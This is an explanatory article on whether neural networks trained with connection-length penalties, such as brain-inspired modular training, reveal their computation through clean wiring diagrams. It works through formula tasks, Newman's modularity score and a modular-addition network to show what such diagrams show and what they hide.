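# Do short-wired neural networks show how they compute? Clean connectivity diagrams and hidden computation

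## What a locality penalty does and what a wiring diagram can show

An artificial neural network consists of many small computing units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products to its own constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. The result is the neuron's activation. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Training adjusts the weights and biases in small steps to reduce a measure of error called the task loss. Because nobody sets the weights by hand, a finished network comes with no explanation of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out, from the weights and activations, what procedure the network follows.

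Some researchers train neural networks to be easier to interpret. They give every neuron a position in space and add a penalty for long connections to the training objective, which shrinks most weights to nearly zero. A connectivity diagram draws neurons as points and weights as lines, with thicker lines for larger weights. The diagram of a network trained this way shows a few lines in clear groups, instead of the dense mesh of an ordinary network. *Seeing Is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) proposed that people could pick out the modules of such a network "with the naked eye".

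The idea matters for AI safety because a network built for inspection could help people check a system for dangerous behaviour, but only if inspecting the network reveals what it computes.

### The price of a long connection

The older ingredient is the L1 penalty. It adds to the task loss the absolute values of all the weights, multiplied by a constant λ (lambda) that sets how much the penalty counts. A locality penalty also multiplies each weight by the length of its connection:

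total loss = task loss + λ × Σ ( |weight| × length )

The sum runs over every connection. If all connections have the same length, this is the L1 penalty again. Some published methods add to it. Liu and colleagues' brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) also swaps neurons from time to time, and the penalty in the spatially embedded recurrent neural network (seRNN) also depends on how easily signals spread through the whole network.

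The penalty removes connections rather than just weakening them, because its slope does not depend on the size of the weight. Shrinking a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty by as much as shrinking it from 2.02 to 2.01. By contrast, the slope of a penalty on squared weights approaches zero as the weight does, so small weights remain. When training settles, a connection of length d can keep a nonzero weight only if shrinking that weight would raise the task loss at a rate of λ × d. If λ is 0.01, that rate is 0.01 per unit of weight for a connection of length 1 and 0.05 for a connection of length 5.

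An ordinary network has no spatial layout for a locality penalty to act on. The order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. If two of them swap places along with their incoming and outgoing weights, every output stays the same, because the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys this permutation symmetry along with several others. The task loss and an L1 penalty are the same for all 3,628,800 orderings of a ten-neuron layer. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is why artificial networks are so much less modular than brains, where a longer nerve fibre takes more energy, volume and time.

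A small example shows how a locality penalty favors one of two layouts of the same network. Two inputs sit side by side, one unit apart. Two hidden neurons sit in a row above them and two outputs in a row above those, with the rows also one unit apart. The left input connects to the left output through one hidden neuron, and the right input connects to the right output through the other. All four weights equal 1. When each hidden neuron is directly between its input and its output, every connection has length 1 and the locality cost (leaving out λ) is 4. If the hidden neurons swap places but keep their connections, every connection runs one unit across and one unit up. Each then has length 2, measured along the grid, and the cost doubles to 8. The swap changes only the drawing, where the two straight paths now cross twice. The outputs are the same, and the L1 penalty is still 4.

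A locality penalty therefore has two effects. It favours one layout among many equivalent ones, which can make a tangled diagram neat without altering any of the network's activations. It also changes the weights, which can alter the computation itself. A reader cannot tell just by looking at a neat diagram how much of its neatness comes from each effect.

### Origins in neuroscience

The idea came from the study of brains. More than a century ago, the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal argued that nervous systems conserve space, material and time, as *Modeling spatial, developmental, physiological, and topological constraints on human brain connectivity* recounts. Most connections between real neurons are short, but *Annual Research Review*, a survey of how brain networks develop, notes that models which only minimize wiring do not reproduce all the features of real brain networks. In *Computational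 Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, Jacobs and Jordan (1992) built such a bias into simulated networks and found that these tended to break tasks into subtasks, with units that responded to local patches of the input. A later study with other learning algorithms did not replicate the result, which cast doubt on its generality, according to Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*. They used simulated evolution instead of learning, and argued that connection costs alone could explain why modules evolve.

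### What the lines leave out

Liu and colleagues draw every weight as a line whose thickness is proportional to the weight divided by the largest weight in its layer. Positive weights are blue and negative weights are red. They say the diagrams look sparse because the eye cannot make out very thin lines. A blank space may therefore contain many small weights, and researchers would have to measure whether these matter when they act together.

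Line thickness is ambiguous in another way. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's outputs unchanged. Zhao and colleagues list this rescaling among the symmetries of such networks. So the function a network computes does not determine how thick its lines are. A locality penalty does, because the total penalty is lowest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing connections contribute equally to it. Thickness then partly reflects geometry. If a neuron has one incoming and one outgoing connection, the longer one ends up thinner.

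A wiring diagram can safely rule out an output's dependence on an input if no path leads from that input to that output and the missing weights are actually zero. For some tasks, this is most of what one wants to know.

A reader can learn much less from a path that does exist. Suppose a network has one input x, two hidden ReLU neurons and one output. The weights into the hidden neurons are 1 and −1, and both weights out are 1. If all biases are zero, the output is the absolute value of x. If the two hidden biases are −1, the output is zero when x is between −1 and 1 and rises outside that range. The two functions are different but have the same connectivity diagram, because the diagram shows weights but not biases. The biases are easy to look up in a network with four connections, but with hundreds of neurons the reader needs some way to find out what each point in the diagram stands for.

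### Features and the neurons that carry them

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents and uses, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a noun is plural. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found the term hard to define and kept three working definitions. Ideally, each neuron would represent one feature, but a polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated ones. The best-known example, which Cammarata revisits in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

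One possible cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or, more generally, dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was usually absent, the network stored more than two, at angles to each other.

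A network can represent three features in a plane by giving each its own direction, 120 degrees apart. It reads a feature by measuring how far the current activity points in that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is present, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, which recovers feature 1 exactly. If features 1 and 2 are present together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features come out at half strength. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as features rarely occur together, which is why superposition depends on features being rare.

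A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose two neurons encode two unrelated features, a and b, with activations a + b and a − b. Both neurons respond to both features, but there are no more features than neurons, and each feature can be recovered without interference: half the sum of the activations is a, and half the difference is b. This is also a distributed code, because the neurons hold the information jointly and neither is enough alone. An activation of 1 in the first neuron, for instance, could come from either feature. A distributed code may have more features than neurons, as in the plane with three directions, or it may have fewer.

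Neuroscientists use a related term, mixed selectivity, for neurons that respond to a mixture of task variables, such as where a target appeared and which way the animal has to turn. These variables may well belong together in the task. Also, a hundred neurons that all mix the same two variables have far more dimensions than they need to represent them. Mixed selectivity by itself is therefore not evidence of superposition. This distinction will matter later, because recurrent networks with a length penalty have more mixed selectivity.

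In 2026, researchers openly disputed how well single neurons can be read in ordinary networks, which are trained without a length cost. Elhage and colleagues had thought that neurons with one clean feature were rare in large language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which are separate networks trained to pull features apart. Cammarata goes further and argues that superposition was the wrong explanation even for InceptionV1, the image model behind much of the early evidence. Cammarata's explanation is that flaws in the architecture crowded the model's later layers and weak tools made them look worse. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined both what activates a neuron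 and what it adds to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally stand for concepts related to the fact, so a code can be distributed and still be readable.

Even if neurons are meaningful units, and so the right points for a wiring diagram, a large model's diagram would have far too many of them to take in at a glance. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on each token, or piece of text, for its predictions to stay almost as good. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the total number of neurons grew about twentyfold, so the number needed still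 rose. The obvious next step is to group the neurons.

### Measuring how far a network falls into groups

The usual measure of structural modularity is Q. As Newman, in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, explains, counting the connections between groups is not enough, since one could get that number down to zero by putting everything into a single group. Q compares the connections inside groups with the number one would expect by chance:

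Q = Σ over groups of [ I / L − ( D / 2L )² ]

Here L is the number of connections in the network, I is the number inside the group, and D is the number of connection ends at the group's neurons. The squared term is the share of connections that would fall inside the group if all the ends were joined at random. For a weighted network, sums of absolute weights replace the counts.

In a network of six neurons, for example, one bridge connection might join two triangles. Three of the seven connections lie inside each triangle, and each triangle has seven of the fourteen connection ends, so Q is 2 × (3/7 − 1/4), or about 0.36. Q depends on the grouping. Moving the neuron at one end of the bridge into the other group lowers Q to about 0.12, and putting all six neurons in one group makes it zero. With g groups of equal size, Q cannot exceed 1 − 1/g, so two groups give at most 0.5. According to *Quality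 functions in community detection* (2007), values of 0.3 to 0.4 usually go with well-defined groups, but random networks can also reach a high Q if one searches for the best division. A researcher therefore needs a random network of the same size for comparison.

Penalizing connection length raises Q. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity rose steadily as the distance penalty got stronger. Q doesn't measure what the groups do, which Clune and colleagues checked separately. They evolved small networks to decide from eight pixels whether there was an object on both the left half and the right half. Some runs selected only for correct answers, and others also penalized connections. After 25,000 generations, the median Q was 0.42 with the penalty and 0.18 without it. In 56% of the runs with the penalty, the most modular division put the left and right inputs in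 different groups, which never happened in the other runs. In 39% of the runs with the penalty and none of the others, they also found a pair of neurons that gave perfect answers to the two sub-questions, "object on the left" and "object on the right".

That is good evidence that a connection cost can produce groups that match the parts of a task. Even so, 61% of the runs with a connection cost ended in a network with no such pair of neurons to label. The cost also raised Q on a problem that does not split into parts, deciding whether any four of the eight pixels were on. Q was lower there than on the problem with two halves, but still higher than in runs without a cost. A connection cost can therefore produce a high Q even when the network has no sub-tasks to separate.

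Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, distinguish structural modularity from functional specialization, which is the degree to which a group of neurons does one sub-task and not the others. Measuring specialization requires running the network and interfering with it, because it can't be calculated from the weights alone.

### Three tests of legibility

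A diagram is visually simple if it shows few lines and they fall into obvious groups. Computational legibility is a stricter standard, which requires that a reader can say what each part represents, predict what removing it does, and state the procedure the network follows. The cases in the sections below have to meet these three tests.

To find out what a part represents, researchers record its activations over many inputs and look for a property that the activations track. They may also train a probe, a small separate network that predicts the property from the activations. A probe can recover information that the rest of the network never uses, so a label based on probing alone may be accurate but not help explain how the network computes.

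Ablation, the removal or replacement of a part, tests whether the network uses that part. It is the counterpart of studying brain injuries, and Béna and Goodman cite work showing that single lesions can mislead. If two neurons carry the same information, removing either one may do no harm, so an experimenter could wrongly conclude that neither matters. The test here also requires the reader to predict which answers will go wrong and how, not just to observe that accuracy fell.

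Stating a network's procedure means giving steps that someone else could follow to get the same outputs, including the mistakes. A circuit is a small part of the network that is enough to reproduce one of its behaviours. Finding a circuit narrows down where to look for the procedure but does not supply the steps, since even a circuit of ten neurons may do something that nobody can describe.

These questions are all easy to answer for the absolute-value network. One hidden neuron holds x when x is positive, and the other holds −x when x is negative. Without the second neuron, the output is right for positive numbers and zero for negative ones. The procedure is to add the two activations. But these answers all depend on the biases being zero, which the diagram doesn't show.

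## Brain-inspired modular training on formulas: a diagram that can be read

The absolute-value network is easy to read because it has only four connections and a known purpose. Liu and colleagues designed brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) so that ordinary training would produce networks nearly that simple. They started with mathematical formulas, where readers can compare the diagram with a known answer. Later sections cover their use of the method on algebra and images of digits.

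### The training procedure

BIMT lays out each layer as a row of evenly spaced neurons. Each row has width A, and neighbouring rows are y* apart. The length d of a connection is the horizontal distance it covers plus y*. For the formulas, Liu and colleagues set A to 2 and y* to 0.1. A connection to the neuron directly above has length 0.1, and one that crosses the whole row has length of about 2.1, so the penalty on the same weight is about twenty times as large for the longer connection. Setting A to zero gives the ordinary L1 penalty.

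BIMT uses the neurons' positions only to calculate the penalty. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) contrasts this with brains, where locality comes from the physical tissue. In BIMT, locality comes only from the penalty, so someone has to choose the geometry. Liu and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a good choice may require knowing something about the task.

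BIMT's penalty covers the biases as well as the weights. Training minimizes

total loss = prediction loss + λ × ( Σ d × |w| + Σ y* × |b| )

where w stands for the weights and b for the biases. A bias has no length of its own, so the method charges it as if it ran straight up to the next row. Biases therefore shrink too, unless the network needs them.

The penalty strength λ is 0.001 for the first 5,000 training steps, 0.01 for the next 10,000 and 0.001 again for the last 5,000. The strong middle phase removes most of the connections. It also keeps the surviving weights smaller than would best fit the data, and the weaker penalty at the end lets them grow back.

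Every 200 steps, the program also tries to swap neurons. Gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights in small steps, cannot move a neuron to another place in its row. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Seeing is Believing with MIT's Ziming Liu*, Liu recalled that an early network looked like a flattened double helix, with strands that crossed and then crossed back. Liu first thought of making the neurons' positions trainable, but Tegmark suggested trying something simpler.

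The program gives each neuron an importance score, the sum of the absolute values of its incoming and outgoing weights. For each of the six highest-scoring neurons in a layer, it looks for the swap that would most reduce that neuron's wiring penalty. If a swap helps, the two neurons trade places along with their weights, which leaves the network's function unchanged. Inputs and outputs can move as well, so the order of the inputs in a finished diagram is a result of training. Swaps happen one layer at a time, so a tangle across several layers can remain.

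### Five ways to train one network

Liu and colleagues compared five training methods on a network with four inputs, two hidden layers, and two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. Both outputs use the same two products, so an efficient network would compute each product once, then add them for one output and subtract them for the other.

Training without any penalty gave the usual dense network. An L1 penalty gave a fairly sparse network, which the authors considered neither modular nor as sparse as it could be. Adding either the length penalty or the swaps made the diagram "reasonably interpretable". Full BIMT, which uses both, gave the simplest diagram, with two parallel modules. Test loss with full BIMT was a little higher than without a penalty but lower than with L1 alone.

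The version with L1 and swaps but no length penalty shows how much layout can affect interpretability. Swaps change only the neurons' positions, which the L1 penalty ignores. Apart from possible side effects on the optimizer, the swaps could therefore only rearrange a network that L1 would have produced anyway, but the authors still found the result easier to interpret.

### Three formulas with known parts

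For the formula tasks, Liu and colleagues drew every input at random between −1 and 1. The neurons used the SiLU, σ(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), a smooth function similar to the ReLU. It is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to z for large positive ones. Each of the three tasks had a structure that a good diagram ought to show.

The first task tested independence with two outputs that had no inputs in common, x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³. The trained network split into two separate parts, one for each pair of inputs. Any network that fits these data well must make the first output nearly independent of x₁ and x₃, because the inputs vary independently and any influence from the wrong ones would add error. A dense network can achieve this with weights that cancel out, but in the BIMT network a reader can see, without running it, that the visible paths don't mix.

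In the second task, the outputs were x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃². A network can save work here by computing each square once and reusing it. The second hidden layer had only three active neurons, which corresponded to the three squares. Each neuron could therefore be labeled with its square, and the lines above it showed which outputs used that square.

The third task was to compute the distance √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²), which requires a sum of squares before the square root. Only one neuron was active in the third hidden layer, so its activation had to contain all the information the network used to compute the distance. Liu and colleagues found that this activation correlated highly with the sum of squares. Correlation alone is weak evidence that the neuron represents that sum, because the distance itself, or another quantity that rises with it, would also correlate with the sum.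 They therefore also plotted the network's output against the neuron's activation and found a curve close to a square root. This supports their interpretation of the neuron as the sum of squares, because the plot would have been a straight line if the activation had already been the distance.

### Working out a square by hand

Liu and colleagues went further than labelling neurons. They took the weights and biases of the sparse networks and wrote out what the networks compute. In the independence task, the part that squares an input came down to

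x² ≈ −1.33x + 1.84σ(1.53x)

At x = 1, the SiLU receives 1.53 and returns 1.53 / (1 + 0.217), or about 1.26. Multiplying by 1.84 gives 2.31, and subtracting 1.33 leaves 0.98. At x = −1, the SiLU receives −1.53 and returns −1.53 / (1 + 4.62), or about −0.27. Multiplying by 1.84 gives −0.50, and adding 1.33 gives 0.83. The correct answer is 1 in both cases.

The formula works because a SiLU is the sum of a straight line and a symmetrical bowl. The line is exactly half the input, and near zero the bowl is close to a quarter of the input squared. In 1.84σ(1.53x), the straight part is about 1.41x. The formula's other term, −1.33x, cancels most of it and leaves the bowl, which resembles x². The remaining 0.08x tilts the bowl slightly, lowering the left side and raising the right. The bowl is also a little too shallow at both ends, so the two errors nearly cancel on the right but add up on the left,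 where the result is too low.

In the shared-features task, the network squares its inputs differently:

x² ≈ 0.35σ( 1.41σ(2.64x) + 1.99σ(−1.80x + 0.05) )

One inner SiLU rises to the right and the other rises to the left with nearly the same steepness. Together they make a rounded V, which the outer SiLU bends into something closer to a parabola. The table compares the two formulas with the true square.

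| x | x² | Independence task | Shared-features task |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3 (outside the training range) | 9 | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The label "this part squares its input" therefore accurately describes two different procedures that make different mistakes. A reader needs the formula to predict those mistakes.

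These formulas meet the strictest of the three tests of legibility, because anyone can follow the steps and get nearly the same answers as the network. But each formula comes from a single trained network. Liu and colleagues warn that the diagrams share a global structure but can vary a good deal with the random starting weights, so a network from another run might square its inputs in yet another way.

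### Deleting weights from a classifier

In the two-moon dataset, a standard toy problem, points in a plane form two interlocking crescents, and the network has to decide which crescent a point belongs to. A network trained with BIMT had six useful hidden neurons and classified every test point correctly.

Liu and colleagues followed the diagram through training. For about the first 1,000 steps, the network mostly learned to fit the data. It then became sparser while keeping connections to both of its outputs, one for each class. After about 3,000 steps, it dropped all connections to one output. It could do this without losing accuracy because the classification depends only on the difference between the two outputs, so one can stay constant while the other varies.

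To find out what each visible weight does, the researchers set the weights to zero one at a time and redrew the boundary between the classes. Removing any of them could cause misclassifications, so none of the visible connections was redundant. This is direct causal evidence, unlike the correlations in the formula tasks. But the researchers did not try to predict each new boundary from the diagram before deleting the weight, and they tested only the visible weights.

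### How much the drawing hides

In a BIMT diagram, each line's thickness is relative to the largest weight in its layer, so a reader cannot use thickness to compare weights in different layers. If the largest weight in one layer is 10, the line for a weight of 0.2 has 2% of the full thickness and is hard to see. A smaller weight of 0.1 may be clearly visible in a layer whose largest weight is 1, because its line has 10% of the full thickness.

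Another experiment by Liu and colleagues bears on whether the invisible weights matter. For the network with two products, they set all weights and biases below a size threshold to zero and measured the test loss. Raising the threshold step by step gives a pruning curve, which shows how the loss depends on the number of parameters left. BIMT and the version with L1 and the length penalty did best, ahead of L1 alone. If the loss stays flat until all the invisible weights are gone, the network doesn't need them. However, Liu and colleagues used the curve to compare training methods, and only on this task. A single threshold for the whole network also doesn't match what is visible in the diagram, since in the example above it would remove the visible weight of 0.1 before the invisible weight of 0.2.

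The handwritten formulas, which contain only a few of the weights, provide better evidence. Averaged over the training range, the squared error is about 0.003 for the formula from the independence task and about 0.0001 for the one from the shared-features task. The full networks have test losses of similar size, 0.0074 and 0.000085, though these are not strictly comparable because they also cover the other parts of the tasks. If the many small weights were doing something important together, formulas without them should be much less accurate than the networks. The visible weights therefore seem to do nearly all of the computation for these two squares.

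Even if every weight were visible, the diagram would still leave out the biases and the activation function. Replacing the SiLU with a ReLU in the first formula for x² would turn the parabola into a lopsided V, with a value of 1.33 at x = −1 and 1.49 at x = 1, but the lines in the diagram would look the same. The diagram also doesn't show the range of the training data. Outside that range, both formulas soon approach straight lines. At x = 3 they give about 4 instead of 9, so the label "x²" would be badly wrong there.

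Liu makes a similar distinction between structure and function in a blog post, *Symbolic Regreesion?*. Finding a structure means finding how the neurons connect, whereas finding a symbolic formula also requires knowing how each neuron processes its signals. Liu argues that the structure is valuable by itself, because a scientist who learns that a quantity is a sum of separate functions has made progress even without identifying them. The formula tasks support that more limited claim well. The diagrams showed which inputs belong together, which quantities the outputs share and where everything passes through a single neuron. Working out that a particular neuron computes a square required activations, biases and some algebra.

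### Accuracy and modularity scores

BIMT made the networks less accurate on all three formulas. In the original paper, the test loss rose from 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 8.5 × 10⁻⁵ for shared features and from 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻³ for composition. The paper calls the drop in performance modest, which is fair in absolute terms but not in relative terms, since the loss grew roughly eightfold and elevenfold. The typical error for composition rose from about 0.01 to about 0.04, for a distance that can be as large as 2.8.

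In the original paper, Liu and colleagues judged modularity by eye. A reviewer for the journal *Entropy* asked them to define the term and measure it. The published version (2024) therefore includes Newman's Q, the score for the extent to which connections fall within groups. It also adds results for L1 alone and averages all results over five runs.

| Task | Test loss: no penalty | Test loss: L1 | Test loss: BIMT | Q: no penalty | Q: L1 | Q: BIMT |
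|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.0052 | 0.0079 | 0.0074 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Shared features | 0.000011 | 0.000012 | 0.000080 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Composition | 0.00012 | 0.00018 | 0.0013 | 0.15 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Two moons | 100% correct | 100% correct | 100% correct | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 |

BIMT has the highest Q on every task. On the three formulas, however, L1 alone accounts for about three quarters or more of the increase over training without a penalty, so most of the measured modularity there comes from sparsity. Penalizing connection length adds between 0.06 and 0.09. That addition reflects a change in the weights, because Q ignores positions and swapping neurons cannot raise it. Q is also a poor guide to how readable a diagram is. Composition has the lowest Q of the three formulas, even though its single neuron for the sum of squares is one of the easiest parts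 to label. Its computation runs through one chain of steps without dividing into separate groups.

The reviewer also questioned the value of a method that reduces accuracy. The authors answered that they could not tell whether sparsity or modularity was responsible. In their table, L1 alone reduced accuracy only slightly on shared features and composition, so most of the loss appeared when the length penalty was added. Modularity itself may still not be the cause, since penalizing length can also make the total penalty heavier.

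### Learning where the neurons belong

Zhou, Dovrolis and Mussmann (2026), in *Learning Computational Structure for Sample-Efficient Prediction*, let training move the neurons, an idea that Liu had set aside in favour of swaps. In their method, Learned Wiring (LeWi), every neuron has a position in a three-dimensional space. Two neurons in neighbouring layers connect only if they are within a fixed distance of each other, and the connection gets stronger as they move closer. Training adjusts both the weights and the positions using only the prediction loss, with no penalty for connection length. Two neurons move closer together if a stronger connection would reduce the error, and further apart if a weaker one would.

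Zhou and colleagues tested LeWi on functions built from smaller ones. In a typical case, four small functions each combine two of the eight inputs, two more functions combine those results, and a last one produces the answer. The network is trained only on inputs and answers, but the researchers know every intermediate value. They can therefore ask the same question about the wiring that Liu and colleagues asked about their diagrams, and measure the result.

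To do so, they grouped nearby neurons within each layer and linked two groups if more than half of the possible connections between them were active. They then used probes to match the groups with the known intermediate values, and compared the links with the true dependencies. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the links found that are correct, with recall, the share of the true dependencies found. It reaches 1 only if both are perfect.

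LeWi's wiring scored more than three times as high on average as untrained or randomized wiring, with F1 between 0.48 and 0.78 across four kinds of target. Part of that score comes from connecting the right inputs, which is easier. For dependencies that start from an intermediate value, the average F1 was 0.473. On the tree of small functions described above, about half of these links were correct, and they covered 38% of the true ones. The wiring clearly reflects the target's structure, but someone who read it as a flowchart would make many mistakes. They also wouldn't have the known intermediate values that Zhou and colleagues used to match the groups. The scores also depend on the rule for forming groups.

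This structure did not appear on every task. LeWi starts with 61% of the possible connections active. That share fell to between 29% and 40% on targets made of small functions, but stayed near 61% on a target that combined all eight inputs at once. In the experiments by Clune and colleagues, by contrast, a penalty on connections raised modularity even for a problem that did not split into parts.

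Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the networks use the intermediate values, which probes alone cannot show. They ran a network on two inputs, copied the part of its activity that seemed to hold one intermediate value in the first run into the second, and checked whether the output changed as the true function would. On the tree, probes recovered the four simplest intermediate values about equally well from the first hidden layer of an ordinary dense network and of LeWi, with scores of about 0.8 out of 1. Copying the values had the expected effect more reliably in LeWi, which had an intervention score of about 0.56, compared with 0.36 for the dense network.

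Zhou and colleagues used BIMT as one of their comparison methods. It predicted the tree slightly better than the dense network did, with an average error of 0.59 against 0.63, while LeWi reached 0.51. A length penalty therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy when training data are limited. Probes also found the intermediate values fairly easily in the BIMT networks, but the intervention scores were not correspondingly high. This doesn't contradict the results on simple formulas, because Zhou and colleagues chose the strength of BIMT's penalty for accuracy, not for a clean diagram, and the test can miss values that a network stores in overlapping or nonlinear ways. But even when probes can find the right quantities, a length penalty doesn't guarantee that the network uses them as their labels suggest.

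## Brain-inspired modular training on algebra: parts that work only together

In the formula tasks, a reader could label one neuron at a time and follow the lines between them. Liu and colleagues also used BIMT, with its length penalty and neuron swaps, to train networks to add numbers on a clock face, combine permutations, or infer a hidden slope from one example. The diagrams for these three tasks also look clean, but no single part gives the answer on its own. Other researchers had studied in detail how ordinary networks solve the addition and permutation tasks, so the diagrams can be compared with their findings.

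### A tree with three branches

In modular addition, sums start again from zero when they reach a fixed number, the modulus. On a twelve-hour clock, for example, three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. Liu and colleagues used a modulus of 59. The network receives two numbers, a and b, scores each of the 59 possible answers, and chooses the one with the highest score. Each number enters the network as an embedding, a list of 32 values that training adjusts along with the weights. Two hidden layers turn the two embeddings into scores. The trained network answered every question correctly.

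Its diagram looks like a tree with three branches, A, B and C, each starting from its own few embedding neurons. To find out what the branches represent, Liu and colleagues plotted the 59 numbers by the values of those neurons. The numbers form a circle in branch A, another circle in branch B, and a three-dimensional bow tie in branch C.

There is a good explanation for the circles. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that had learned to add modulo 113. It places each number a on a circle at the angle 2πka/113, where the frequency k is how many times the full set of numbers winds around. It then combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs' angles to get those of the sum, and adds this amount to the score of each answer c:

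cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / 113 )

The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when c is the right answer. The network used five frequencies, and a weighted sum of the five corresponding cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in its scores.

Nanda and colleagues needed Fourier analysis, which splits a pattern into waves, to find those frequencies. In the BIMT network, plotting the values of individual neurons is enough to reveal the circles, probably because the penalty also covers the embeddings. The diagram helps with branches A and B by showing which neurons to plot. The bow tie is harder to interpret. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained many transformers to add modulo 59, and only 34% of the one-layer models had circular embeddings. Others had lines or looping three-dimensional curves, and the researchers left the question of how these work for later study.

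### Three branches, but not three voters

Liu and colleagues then removed one branch at a time. Accuracy fell from 100% to 15.25% without branch A, 29.33% without B and 33.67% without C. Guessing would give 1.7%. They called the result "quite surprising", so they had evidently not predicted it from the diagram. They attribute it to the branches cooperating in a way "similar to majority voting for error correction".

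The measured accuracies rule out a majority vote in the usual sense. For three voters to produce a perfect majority, at least two must be right on every question. Removing the other voter leaves two that agree on the right answer, so at least one of the three possible removals preserves the right answer on each question. The three accuracies after removal must therefore add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 78%.

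Branches could also combine their outputs by adding scores, as the frequencies do in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. An idealised example shows what removing a branch would then do. Each branch has its own frequency k and adds cos(2πk(a + b − c)/59) to the score of answer c. The frequencies 1, 7 and 17 are only illustrative. The right answer gets 1 from every branch, and the margin is its score minus that of the highest-scoring wrong answer.

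| Frequencies present | Score of the right answer | Best wrong score | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three | 1 | 0.994 | 0.0057 |
| 1 and 7 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 1 and 17 | 2 | 1.73 | 0.27 |
| 7 and 17 | 2 | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| 1, 7 and 17 | 3 | 2.21 | 0.79 |

A single wave is almost as high next to its peak as at the peak, so one branch barely separates the right answer from its closest rivals. The three waves all peak together at the right answer and never come close to doing so anywhere else, which makes the margin nearly 140 times as large. Training therefore favours keeping several branches, because a network with only one would need much larger weights to produce the same margin, and larger weights increase the penalty.

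Removing a branch shrinks the margin but leaves it positive, so two ideal branches would still get every answer right. Real scores contain errors, and a smaller margin makes mistakes more likely, but even sizeable errors would not be enough to explain the collapse. If each score were off by an independent random amount of up to 0.39 in either direction, about the most that three branches could always withstand, two branches would still be right more than half the time. With one branch removed, the trained network was right about a third of the time at best.

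This suggests that the later layers do more than add up separate contributions. Liu and colleagues noticed that many of their trees repeat a pattern in which three neurons in the first hidden layer feed one neuron in the second. Suppose the receiving neuron is a ReLU, and its three inputs and their weights are all 1. If its bias is −2, the output is 1 when all three inputs are present and 0 when any of them is missing. If its bias is 0, losing one input only reduces the output from 3 to 2. The diagram looks the same in both cases because it doesn't show biases.

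The example cannot show what happened in the trained network. The network's branches may have unequal strengths, branch C is not a circle, and removing a branch may push later neurons into a range of activity that did not occur in training. Distinguishing these possibilities would require recording the second hidden layer before and after each removal.

### Blind spots, noise and remainders

Networks trained without BIMT can also depend on several frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of the five frequencies their network used from the scores, the loss rose sharply, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

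Zhong and colleagues found one reason why a network may need several circles. They distinguished two procedures, the Clock and the Pizza. The Clock adds the angles of the two numbers, which requires multiplication. Transformers can do this multiplication with attention, which combines information from different positions in the input. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' places on the circle and works out the answer from its direction. Networks that used little or no attention tended to learn the Pizza.

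In the Pizza algorithm, a circle gives almost no information about the sum of two numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on it. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. The midpoint of both pairs is the centre of the circle, although one pair adds up to 8 and the other to 10. In the formula for the scores, the cosine is multiplied by |cos(πk(a − b)/59)|. For frequency 1 and two numbers that are 29 apart, this factor is 0.027, so the circle contributes almost nothing. Circles with other frequencies have this problem with other pairs. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network's embedding, accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 91.4% for three circles.

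The BIMT network also has no attention, so similar blind spots may explain some of its losses. But with two of its three branches left, it did no better than the Pizza network did with one circle, except when branch C was missing, and then it was better by less than one percentage point.

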